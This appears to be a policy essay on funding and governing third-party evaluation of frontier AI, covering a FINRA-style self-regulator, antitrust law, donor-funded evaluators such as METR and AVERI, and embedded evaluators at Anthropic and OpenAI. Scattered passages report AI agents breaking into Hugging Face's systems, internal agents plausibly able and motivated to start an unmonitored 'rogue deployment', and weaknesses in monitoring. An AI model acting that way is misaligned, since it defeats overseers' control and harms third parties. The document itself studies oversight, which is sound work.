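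FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms. The industry funds its $1.3bn budget, which is almost as large as that of its government supervisor, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). FINRA examines members, fines them, and can suspend them or bar them permanently. The SEC must approve FINRA's rules and can change them, though minor rule changes take effect as soon as FINRA publishes them, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. The SEC also requires a majority of FINRA's directors to come from outside the industry.

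Under Thomas's plan, Congress would create a new agency to play the SEC's part and would require every AI company above certain thresholds to join a self-regulatory body. The thresholds could depend on computing, revenue and research spending. The agency would designate the Frontier Model Forum as that body, and the Forum would get a new board made up of independent directors and one director from each member. In Thomas's example, a developer whose model scores above a set level on a test of biological risk would have to run further tests before release. If it released the model without them, the Forum could suspend the model and fine the company.

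A dozen AI companies could not spread the cost of a body like FINRA as widely as its 3,000 brokerage firms do. If the body had FINRA's budget, each company would pay more than $100m on average. But a much smaller body would still be far larger than the present Forum, and its members could not save money by leaving.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, made a similar proposal in July 2026 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Most of the money would come from industry, because the body would need expensive staff and a great deal of computing. At first, developers would voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, every frontier model, wherever it came from, would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. The body would consult developers on its early tests and later write secret ones of its own.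 Models below the frontier would be exempt.

The voluntary stage is easier to start, and it would let the body find out whether its tests work before the law requires them. But developers can stay out without penalty during this stage. They have a reason to join early and influence the tests if they expect them to become compulsory soon, but not if they doubt that the law will ever be passed.

Events since July have made the doubt more reasonable. By September 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning to set up their own body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They had first wanted federal supervision, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support inside the administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The body is provisionally named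 the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. The reports did not explain how it would enforce these standards.

FINRA can punish its members because a stockbroker that loses its membership loses its business, whereas an AI developer that left the new authority would lose only the authority's approval. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has already rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should answer for its own products. Meta could benefit from any trust the authority creates while spending nothing on it and releasing models on its own schedule. The three founders might go ahead anyway, since together they have a great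 deal to lose from an accident or harsher laws, but Meta's absence makes it harder for them to be strict.

Smaller companies have the opposite worry, that the leading developers will use the body against them. In September the chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian developer, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Thomas thinks the danger is smaller than it is for stockbrokers, because a frontier model already costs billions of dollars and following the rules would add little to that. But Cohere also objected to who would write the rules, and a rule can favour the companies that write it even if it is cheap to follow. For instance, a test might reward safeguards that only a company hosting its own model can use, which would count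 against developers that let anyone download theirs.

FINRA's own history gives the critics some support. In 1994, researchers noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market hardly ever quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept their profit margins wide. The industry's self-regulator had not stopped the practice. The SEC responded by requiring more public members on the self-regulator's governing board. Thomas treats this as a lesson that an AI body could learn in advance. But the correction came from a government supervisor, which the planned authority would not have.

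### Antitrust law

Under American antitrust law, agreements between rivals can be illegal even when their motives are good. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat some agreements, including those to fix prices, restrict output or divide up a market, as illegal without considering whether they did any good. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

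Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, uses this distinction to sort the possible forms of safety cooperation. Paying jointly for a test looks fairly safe legally, unlike agreeing on what to charge customers. If developers promised not to undercut each other so that all of them could afford safety research, a court could rule the promise illegal even if the research was good. The same would probably be true if members of a shared evaluator agreed to recover its fees through a common surcharge. Competing buyers can also break the law by fixing what they pay a supplier, so an evaluation fund shouldn't let developers settle the assessors' pay among themselves. Koivula and Tlaie want an independent non-profit to administer their fund partly for this reason.

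Tests become legally riskier when they have consequences for release. Felstead considers a "mutual auditor", an idea from Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, which would examine the models of several developers. Each developer would agree to pause some of its work if its own model or a competitor's failed. A court might see this as competitors agreeing to restrict output, since one company's dangerous model would require all the others to hold back theirs. Felstead thinks an independent auditor with objective tests would have a reasonable but not certain argument for the more lenient analysis. If each developer decided for itself how to respond to the auditor's findings, there would be no agreement to challenge in court, but developers would also be free to ignore the findings.

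The antitrust question became pressing in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive called for the industry to slow down. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, existing legal protections cover agreements to do so only in part. The main one, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, guarantees a lenient "rule-of-reason" analysis for qualifying joint research and can limit a successful plaintiff to its actual losses instead of three times as much. A related law gives the same analysis to bodies that develop technical standards, and Felstead's *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) suggests investigating whether a mutual auditor could count as one. But the research law excludes agreements to restrict output, so Felstead proposes a narrow amendment that would allow temporary limits in response to a specific danger, with outside review.

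Officials from both parties have replied that developers don't need an exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects their statements. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said regulation combined with an exemption sounded like "moat-digging", meaning leading companies would use the combination to keep competitors out. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of antitrust at the Justice Department, said the law doesn't prohibit genuine cooperation on safety and security. Stanley Woodward, who now runs the department's antitrust division, offered to meet any developer with a concern. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) dismisses the request for an exemption as a "ruse".

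These replies are fairly convincing for testing and sharing warnings. The Forum's members have exchanged information under a formal agreement since March 2025, and in the same year OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may have kept them from testing unreleased models, but they also had commercial reasons for secrecy. There is also a government precedent in cybersecurity. In 2014 the two federal agencies said that sharing technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to break the law, and in 2015 Congress added an exemption for it.

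The assurances don't remove all legal risk, because federal officials can't stop customers, competitors or state governments from suing. A developer that wants more certainty can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter on a specific plan. The agencies could also replace their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which they withdrew in December 2024 over Ferguson's dissent. Courts may find either kind of guidance persuasive, but it doesn't bind them.

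A law that requires developers to pass a test or pause their work would remove most of this risk, since a company that obeys a legal requirement isn't conspiring with its competitors. This is one of Thomas's main arguments for copying FINRA, whose rules have government approval. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI would begin without that protection. If its members pressed an outsider to join, for example by agreeing not to buy from cloud companies that served the outsider, they would risk a lawsuit for organising a boycott.

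## Donors and evaluators who refuse developers' money: METR and AVERI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic will have to convince outsiders that a standards body they founded could fail one of their own models. METR and AVERI, two American non-profits, avoid part of this problem by refusing developers' cash and relying mainly on donations.

Donors funded third-party evaluation early because nobody else had to pay for it. Miles Brundage, who co-founded AVERI after seven years at OpenAI, said in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (Kahn, 2026) that no one was forcing developers to work with outside experts. Koivula and Tlaie write that philanthropy helped fill the gap.

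### METR's donors

METR grew out of ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit led by the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano. The centre hired Beth Barnes, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, to run the team, which became a separate organisation in 2023, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026). In a statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it should not be considered to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, because its early tests of them were informal pilots. Its priority was to develop methods that governments, developers or other evaluators could use.

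METR's first large grant paid for the same kind of work. In October 2024 the Audacious Project, which brings wealthy donors together to fund a few projects each year, committed about $38m to Canary, a joint programme of METR and the research institute RAND. About $17m of this was for METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). The Audacious Project's supporters include the Gates Foundation and MacKenzie Scott. RAND (2024) promised tools that all frontier developers could use, and said that sharing them would make it much easier for newer organisations to start. A commercial evaluator would have little reason to pay for tools that help rivals enter its market.

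METR's fundraising has since grown quickly. In its *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025), METR told donors that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5m in 2026, or $15m in all. By 14 August 2026, it had raised commitments of about $71m in six months, according to METR's *Updates*. These are promises that donors may pay over several years. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR had around 35 employees and advertised salaries of up to $503,000. If each employee cost $500,000 a year, $71m would pay for 35 employees for about four years.

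METR's listed supporters include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and Britain's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. METR has not accepted money from AI companies, and it turns down donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. It does accept free tokens, the units in which developers charge for use of their models, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

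### AVERI's donors

AVERI launched in January 2026 with $7.5m of the $13m it wanted. The full amount would fund 14 staff for two years, at about $460,000 per person per year. AVERI is mostly a think tank. It writes standards, builds tools and runs a few pilot audits, and it expects accounting firms, testing companies and start-ups to do most of the auditing later.

AVERI's donors are therefore paying the kind of founding costs that income from certificates cannot yet repay. They include Coefficient Giving (a large grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy), Halcyon Futures, the former Y Combinator president Geoff Ralston, and Fathom. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage lists all the organisation's backers and says that no donor supplies a majority of the money.

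Some of these donors stand to gain more from audits than the general public does. Brundage told Kahn that the insurer AIUC gave money because auditors could check whether companies comply with the standards AIUC writes. The licensed verifiers that Fathom promotes would need audit methods. AVERI endorsed the Illinois bill that will require outside audits from 2028.

AVERI and METR both refuse cash from frontier developers and their executives. AVERI accepts donations from the developers' other employees, who Brundage says "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability, but METR does not. METR's rule is safer because many employees hold shares in their company, though ordinary employees have less reason than executives to want a lenient audit. AVERI also accepts credits for model use from six companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

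### Who contributed to the double-blind test

A test that AVERI ran in August 2026 shows that an evaluation can need more than money. Evaluators want to keep their questions secret from developers, who want to keep their model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) secret from evaluators. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to protect both. The two sides send encrypted material into a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that neither can look inside, and the model answers the questions there. AVERI used this method to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models.

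| Contributor | What it gave | What it gained |
|---|---|---|
| Google | The model, staff time and its cloud's secure hardware | A private report, and a demonstration of its own cloud security |
| MLCommons | AILuminate questions that no model had seen | A test that did not expose its questions |
| AVERI | Staff to handle the encrypted questions and judge the answers | A working example of an audit method it promotes |
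| OpenMined | The software that connected the two sides | Its first use with real secrets on both sides |
| Coefficient Giving | Years of support for that software, and part of AVERI's budget | Nothing reserved for itself |

Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own questions. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* credits Coefficient Giving with supporting PySyft since its early prototypes, so Coefficient Giving helped fund two of the participants.

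Asked whether DeepMind had paid, Brundage replied that AVERI took no compensation (MINT Research, *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, 2026). *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presents the method as a way for customers and policymakers to trust results, but they don't have any yet, because AVERI gave Google a confidential report and nobody published a safety score. Google also kept some control, since AVERI couldn't inspect all the code and Google's own services verified that the enclave was genuine.

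This was a reasonable way to pay for a pilot, but it would be hard to repeat for every new model. The secure hardware adds less than 5% to the cost of computing, and Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were the main bottleneck. Those take skilled people's time, which each participant gave for its own reasons. MLCommons and OpenMined may give less of it to later tests. Brundage doesn't expect donations to pay for auditing at scale either. He has suggested a pooled industry fund, or a rule that developers may pay for their auditor but not choose it.

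### How few funders there are

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, presented in 2026 at the machine-learning conference ICML, provides the broadest evidence on who pays. It traces every evaluation cited in 75 system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model and its tests, to an evaluator and its funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal, leaving about 166 that were not. The same few outside evaluators recur across developers, and some developers fund an evaluator that helps test their models.

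A small group of foundations, companies and governments supplies much of the outside evaluators' funding, which is more concentrated than chance would produce. Some concentration is to be expected, because few foundations are interested in AI safety and a donor that likes one evaluator will probably like a similar one. But if a few funders changed their minds, it could affect most of the field.

The study can only count what developers, evaluators and funders disclose, so it may understate how much developers pay. If a developer hired a consultant and never mentioned it, for example, the study would miss both the test and the payment. It could also miss evaluations published outside system cards, such as METR's reviews of developers' risk reports. And it counts a quick set of questions the same as a month-long investigation. The 68% is therefore a much better measure of whose tests developers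 cite than of how much outside scrutiny their models receive.

### Why donors pay when others benefit

Like the foundations behind the AI Safety Fund, METR's and AVERI's donors can count benefits to other people as a gain. In Olson's terms, one of five developers might weigh only a fifth of a test's value against its cost, while a donor that cares about everyone's safety weighs almost all of it. Such a donor would want even developers that paid nothing to read the results.

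Spending by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) fits this description. Open Philanthropy invited proposals until April 2025 for work on testing what AI systems can do, because it thought such tests were "not on track for the role they are expected to play". It expected to give $0.2m to $5m per project over six months to two years, and people could apply for money to found new organisations. A founder with such a grant doesn't have to recover the setup costs from fees, which the hypothetical certifier with $15m in founding costs struggled to do.

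METR's best-known research would have been hard for anyone to sell. It found that the length of task an AI agent can complete had doubled about every seven months over six years. Forecasters, governments and every developer use this figure, and METR couldn't have charged them all once the first had read it.

Donors can still free ride on each other. Suppose two foundations both think a $10m testing programme is well worth funding, but one would otherwise spend the money on malaria and the other on climate research. Each would rather the other paid so that it could spend its own $10m on its preferred cause, so both might wait. Joint funds such as the Audacious Project reduce this problem by having donors decide together.

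### What donors can't buy

Donations can pay for staff, computing and, at list price, extensive testing of released models, but they can't buy access to models that a developer keeps to itself. METR depended on such access for its first Frontier Risk Report, which studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives the main conclusion, that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents that run without any human knowing.

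*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff and is not independent enough. It adds that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of access at Anthropic, and evaluators at the lowest need the company's permission to publish. METR has the highest level, where Anthropic has given up its right to block reports. This is an improvement, but Anthropic decides who gets this access. Zvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that METR is also one of four evaluators that agreed in November to work inside OpenAI.

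Free model use creates a weaker dependence. Suppose an evaluator spends $10m of donations a year and uses another $5m worth of free tokens. If developers stopped providing the tokens, it would have to raise another $5m a year or run fewer tests. Donors could cover the difference for released models, and METR's recent fundraising suggests that they might. An evaluator with credits from several developers also loses less if one of them takes offence. But no donor can replace a developer's permission to study its unreleased model, so refusing developers' cash protects an evaluator much less against losing that access than against losing a fee.

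### Donors who know each other and think alike

Several of METR's main donors have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity to where it does the most good and has put large sums into work on AI risk. Evaluators' donors also overlap a lot. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks and tracks AI progress, reports in *Support us* that it has received money from Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which METR also names as donors.

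A shared outlook probably affects the questions evaluators ask more than the answers they get. METR studies whether developers are losing control of AI agents, and the Canary grant was for finding dangerous capabilities. Donors who worried more about discrimination in hiring would have paid for different tests. Fire insurers' money similarly narrowed the early work of Underwriters Laboratories.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, objects more broadly that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund the charities that fund evaluators, and that staff move between all three. He asks how people would feel if evaluators of BP and Shell had a similar arrangement, with a charity in between. He also holds METR to a test from its own conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether full disclosure would leave a reasonable outsider with "materially less trust in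 the assessment".

In September 2026 the writer Kevin Bass claimed, more specifically, that Anthropic shares belonging to the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz help fund Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, which in turn support METR. Protos reported the claim in *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* without checking it. Forbes had reported that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved an Anthropic stake into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025, and it later put the donated holding at up to 0.8% of the company. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965bn, 0.8% would be worth more than $7bn. Moskovitz replied that the shares are entirely in the foundation and bring no personal benefit, and Coefficient Giving's chief executive said the shares had not gone to Coefficient Giving.

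The last connection Bass draws is the weakest. METR's published list names neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving, though it ends with "many others", which could include them. AVERI does name Coefficient Giving. A foundation that owned Anthropic shares would have more to give away if Anthropic did well, which is a conflict of interest even if nobody gets richer. That conflict is less direct than the one at Moody's, where owners whose investments got favourable ratings could keep the profits.

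These donors' interests could also conflict. A donor who fears an AI catastrophe might welcome alarming findings about Anthropic, while one whose foundation holds Anthropic shares might prefer reassuring ones. METR has published some unwelcome findings. In March 2026, for example, it reported that a staff member had found several new weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring. This is some evidence that METR's donors don't suppress bad news, but it doesn't show whether METR softened other findings.

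Refusing donations does not remove an evaluator's other ties to developers, such as friendships, which may matter as much as money. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

### Whether the money will last

Koivula and Tlaie call philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient. It now looks sufficient for METR. Barnes has said that METR has trouble finding researchers, not money, and the salaries it advertises show how hard it must compete with developers for them. But METR is the most famous evaluator in the field. AVERI opened with 58% of the money it wanted, and a small group studying a less fashionable risk might struggle to raise even that.

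The word "unpredictable" is more accurate. METR went from asking for about $15m to raising $71m within a year, and donors can cut their giving just as fast. Some donors' wealth may depend on AI companies' share prices, in which case a crash could reduce donations just when developers were also looking to cut costs. A multi-year commitment protects an evaluator for a while, but METR would eventually have to persuade the same donors again or find a government or an industry fund to replace them.

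### A standard written by evaluators

Evaluators have also founded a shared body, the AI Evaluator Forum. AVERI was one of its founders, and the Forum had twelve member organisations by November 2026. It launched publicly in San Diego, where it released AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations, according to Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*. Transluce is a non-profit research laboratory whose head of governance, Conrad Stosz, chairs the Forum. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for an evaluation to count as independent and comes with a checklist for evaluators to fill in. The Forum doesn't certify AI models.

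Evaluators have a practical reason to want common terms. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes an imbalance of power between evaluators and developers, with no uniform rules to correct it. Suppose five evaluators could test a new model, and four insist on full control over their conclusions. The developer can hire the fifth. If all five insist, the developer has to accept their terms or go without an outside test. Common terms only help if customers or governments would notice the missing test, because otherwise the developer can skip it without consequence.

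A standard also helps those who write it, by distinguishing them from consultants who will approve anything and by giving lawmakers a text to borrow. This is timely because California has begun writing rules for evaluators. More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 in favour of standards for the profession, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). A standard is also cheap to create. AVERI lent some staff to help write AEF-1, whereas a body that tested models would need laboratories, computing and access.

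Under AEF-1, a company must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator testing its system, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest. Brundage calls the standard an early "bronze" one and wants a "gold" version detailed enough to settle when auditors should see information about a model's training and whether they should work on the company's laptops.

AEF-1 has gaps even as a minimum. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that the AEF-1 checklist covers whether staff on an evaluation simultaneously work for the developer or a direct competitor, but not whether they recently did or hope to. One METR evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic during an assessment of the company, and the checklist still correctly recorded "No". METR disclosed the talks separately, which is how Bak-Coleman knew about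 them. By comparison, the journal PNAS treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

The rule on control also covers only the company under test. A rival developer could control the evaluator without breaking that rule, though the evaluator would have to disclose any shares the rival held. Anthropic invested in the AI research company Goodfire in April 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI announced Goodfire as one of its outside assessors. There is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire, but an evaluator whose investor competes with the company under test could have a reason to judge that company harshly.

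These gaps may partly reflect who wrote the standard. Evaluators hire many of their staff from developers because few other people know how frontier models work, so a ban on recent employees would deprive them of researchers they badly need. They have a much weaker excuse for not asking about recent jobs, since adding that question to the checklist would exclude nobody and would let readers decide how much a former employer matters.

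Bak-Coleman also raises the problem that evaluators hope developers will invite them back, and disclosure helps much less with this. Nearly every evaluator of unreleased models has this conflict, including those that take no money from anyone they test, so declaring it wouldn't help a reader choose between them. To be free of it, an evaluator would need a right to test again regardless of what it had published, which neither donors nor other evaluators can grant.

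## Developers that hire their own outside evaluators

Donors can pay evaluators' salaries, but evaluators need a developer's permission to study its unreleased models unless a law requires access. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outsiders much deeper access than before, and Anthropic hired a firm to use it. Each developer has made its own contracts with evaluators it chose, so these arrangements haven't created a shared body. But Anthropic expects to spend far more on this work than developers have paid into any joint organisation.

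### From pledges to contracts

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing that AI companies should improve their models' capabilities more slowly. The essay committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a matching pledge the same day, according to Zvi. The pledges followed a summer in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. A wave of admissions about similar incidents followed the break-in, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

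On 18 September, Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty is to assess Anthropic's models, test their safeguards and try to make them misbehave. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says such evaluators should have access "comparable to an employee's". They would observe models during training, follow release decisions and speak directly to staff. This would let them check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, which nobody can learn by testing a finished model.

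On 29 September, President Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that includes independent evaluation among its four safety measures. According to Reuters, it did not specify how to carry out the reviews. Trump called it "morally binding", which suggests that a developer that ignored it would face embarrassment but no legal penalty.

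On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It said the work supported its commitments under the accord. Zvi points out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger September pledge, and reads the announcement as a possible retreat from it.

### The billion dollars, and who pays OpenAI's assessors

Anthropic pays Accenture directly. It cites the "importance and urgency of this work" as the reason, but says that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic had already proposed such funding in June, as The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* notes. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) points out that it is awkward for a company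 to pay its evaluator while saying that somebody else should.

Anthropic wrote that it and Accenture "each expect to invest at least $1 billion" over five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation. The figure refers to each company's own spending, and neither has put the sum into a fund for evaluators. Anthropic's share could include its own staff, software and computing, so Accenture's fee may be much smaller.

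Even so, the $1bn that Anthropic expects to spend over five years is $200m a year. The Frontier Model Forum's entire revenue in 2025 was $3m, and even the largest developer would pay only about $50m into the AI Assessment Fund that Koivula and Tlaie propose. If Anthropic spends close to what it expects, a shortage of money can't be the main reason developers have not built a shared evaluator.

Anthropic has also discussed pilots in which non-profits, including METR, would cover their own costs. OpenAI has agreed to similar terms with at least two of its four assessors.

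| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI | Who pays its staff |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine safety training or controls, their own or their successors' | Unclear |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Unclear, but probably OpenAI |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards | METR, which refuses developers' money |
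| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar faults | Transluce |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest terms. Neither Transluce nor its staff will accept payment from OpenAI, which will cover computing costs and provide devices and desks. OpenAI is also supplying Apollo with tools and computing, though this doesn't show whether OpenAI pays Apollo a fee as well. Goodfire sells its technology to AI developers, and OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's findings. Zvi thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

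When a non-profit checks a very rich company without pay, its donors bear part of the cost. A team of six working for four months, at $500,000 a year each, would cost $1m. A developer like OpenAI could easily pay that, so the non-profits must be giving up the money to protect their independence, and their donors are in effect paying for that independence on the public's behalf.

### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

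Accenture also earns money by helping companies use Anthropic's models. In December 2025 the two formed a joint business group, and Anthropic (2025) said about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on its model Claude. Accenture advertises a "ready-made bench of Claude experts" and sells Cyber.AI, a security product the two launched together.

On the day Anthropic announced the evaluation contract, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what embedded evaluators would need to be "meaningfully independent". They wrote that frontier developers should not own or govern the evaluators, and that evaluators should not have "other significant commercial business" with developers or accept payment that depends on their findings. Accenture has other business with Anthropic, and training 30,000 people suggests that it is significant.

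This could matter more than the evaluation fee. If each of those 30,000 people brought in just $10,000 a year of Claude-related work, Accenture would earn $300m a year from it. A report that discouraged businesses from using Claude would put that income at risk, even if Anthropic had no say over what Faculty wrote.

Accenture still has some reasons to be careful. Many of its customers would be furious if it vouched for a model that then harmed them. It also has a similar partnership with OpenAI, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025), so it doesn't depend on Anthropic alone. But because it sells both companies' models, it still has an interest in businesses trusting AI, and the same objection would apply if it also evaluated OpenAI.

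### What evaluators may see

Transluce says its access "is not comparable" to the "employee-like access" Altman had spoken of. For six weeks from early December, its staff can use a handful of OpenAI's models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can also read selected tests, many transcripts and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. OpenAI also approves each team member.

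Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to staff the company hasn't already approved.

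METR's assessment covers one training run, and OpenAI acknowledged that this was less than METR had proposed. METR and OpenAI have yet to agree on the scope of a second assessment, of how OpenAI monitors its models. Zvi notes that none of the four agreements covers whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, although checking this is one of the main reasons to embed an outside evaluator in a company.

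The work can still be useful despite these limits. Outsiders can rarely examine a model partway through training, and they may learn more from a few weeks with the right transcripts than from a year of testing the public version. Transluce and OpenAI also plan a broader assessment in early 2027. But calling all of this "embedded evaluation" makes it hard for outsiders to see how much less OpenAI has granted than Altman promised.

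### What evaluators may publish

OpenAI had considerable control over evaluators' reports before September. METR tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June and disclosed in its published account that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the account (METR, 2026). METR and the safety non-profit Redwood Research then each sent a researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring system from 21 July to 11 August. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

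In September, Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people familiar with the private negotiations told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

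Anthropic told Reuters that this description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, conclusions and publications. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got used to working together. OpenAI said it sought approval only over the redaction of confidential information, not over the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

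Anthropic's distinction gives the most freedom to evaluators Anthropic already knows. One practical argument for this is that new evaluators are more likely to reveal a secret by accident. But new evaluators also have the most reason to please Anthropic in the hope of more work, so their reports are the ones readers would most want published without needing Anthropic's approval.

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is one example of a compromise. Apollo will publish two reports, including a list of the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but not because it looks bad, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

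The rule on conversations is stricter. If an engineer tells Apollo's team that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo can publish this only after OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, perhaps from system logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to the deal. Readers would learn that something was missing, which is better than a silent omission, but they would not learn that the monitor was off.

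Transluce has editorial control of its report and can state publicly whether redactions affected its conclusions. It cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full version, including findings withheld from the public, will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees the company.

An evaluator's wish to be invited back may also matter more than its formal rights. METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face incident was planned as two days at OpenAI but grew to six days over three visits. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They later changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and said OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they also said that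 the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report. This is unusually direct evidence that an evaluator can soften a report without receiving any money from the developer.

### What the developer gets for its money

The most concrete benefit to a developer is the evaluator's private findings. OpenAI said the summer review of its monitoring had helped it strengthen its safeguards, and a developer would want that knowledge even if nobody else knew about the review. While OpenAI was trying to understand its security breaches, its leaders spoke several times with Goodfire, whose tools aim to explain why models behave as they do, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. This motive gives a developer good reason to want a competent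 evaluator who will tell it bad news, but no reason to let the evaluator share that news with anyone else.

A developer can profit from the trust an outside evaluation creates only if outsiders hear about the evaluation. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists trust among its reasons for inviting outside tests, along with finding blind spots and checking its own safety claims. Accenture's name may especially help Anthropic with business customers, many of whom know Accenture but have never heard of METR. The companies most skeptical of AI probably don't read technical reports on deception in training, but a familiar consultant's involvement might reassure them.

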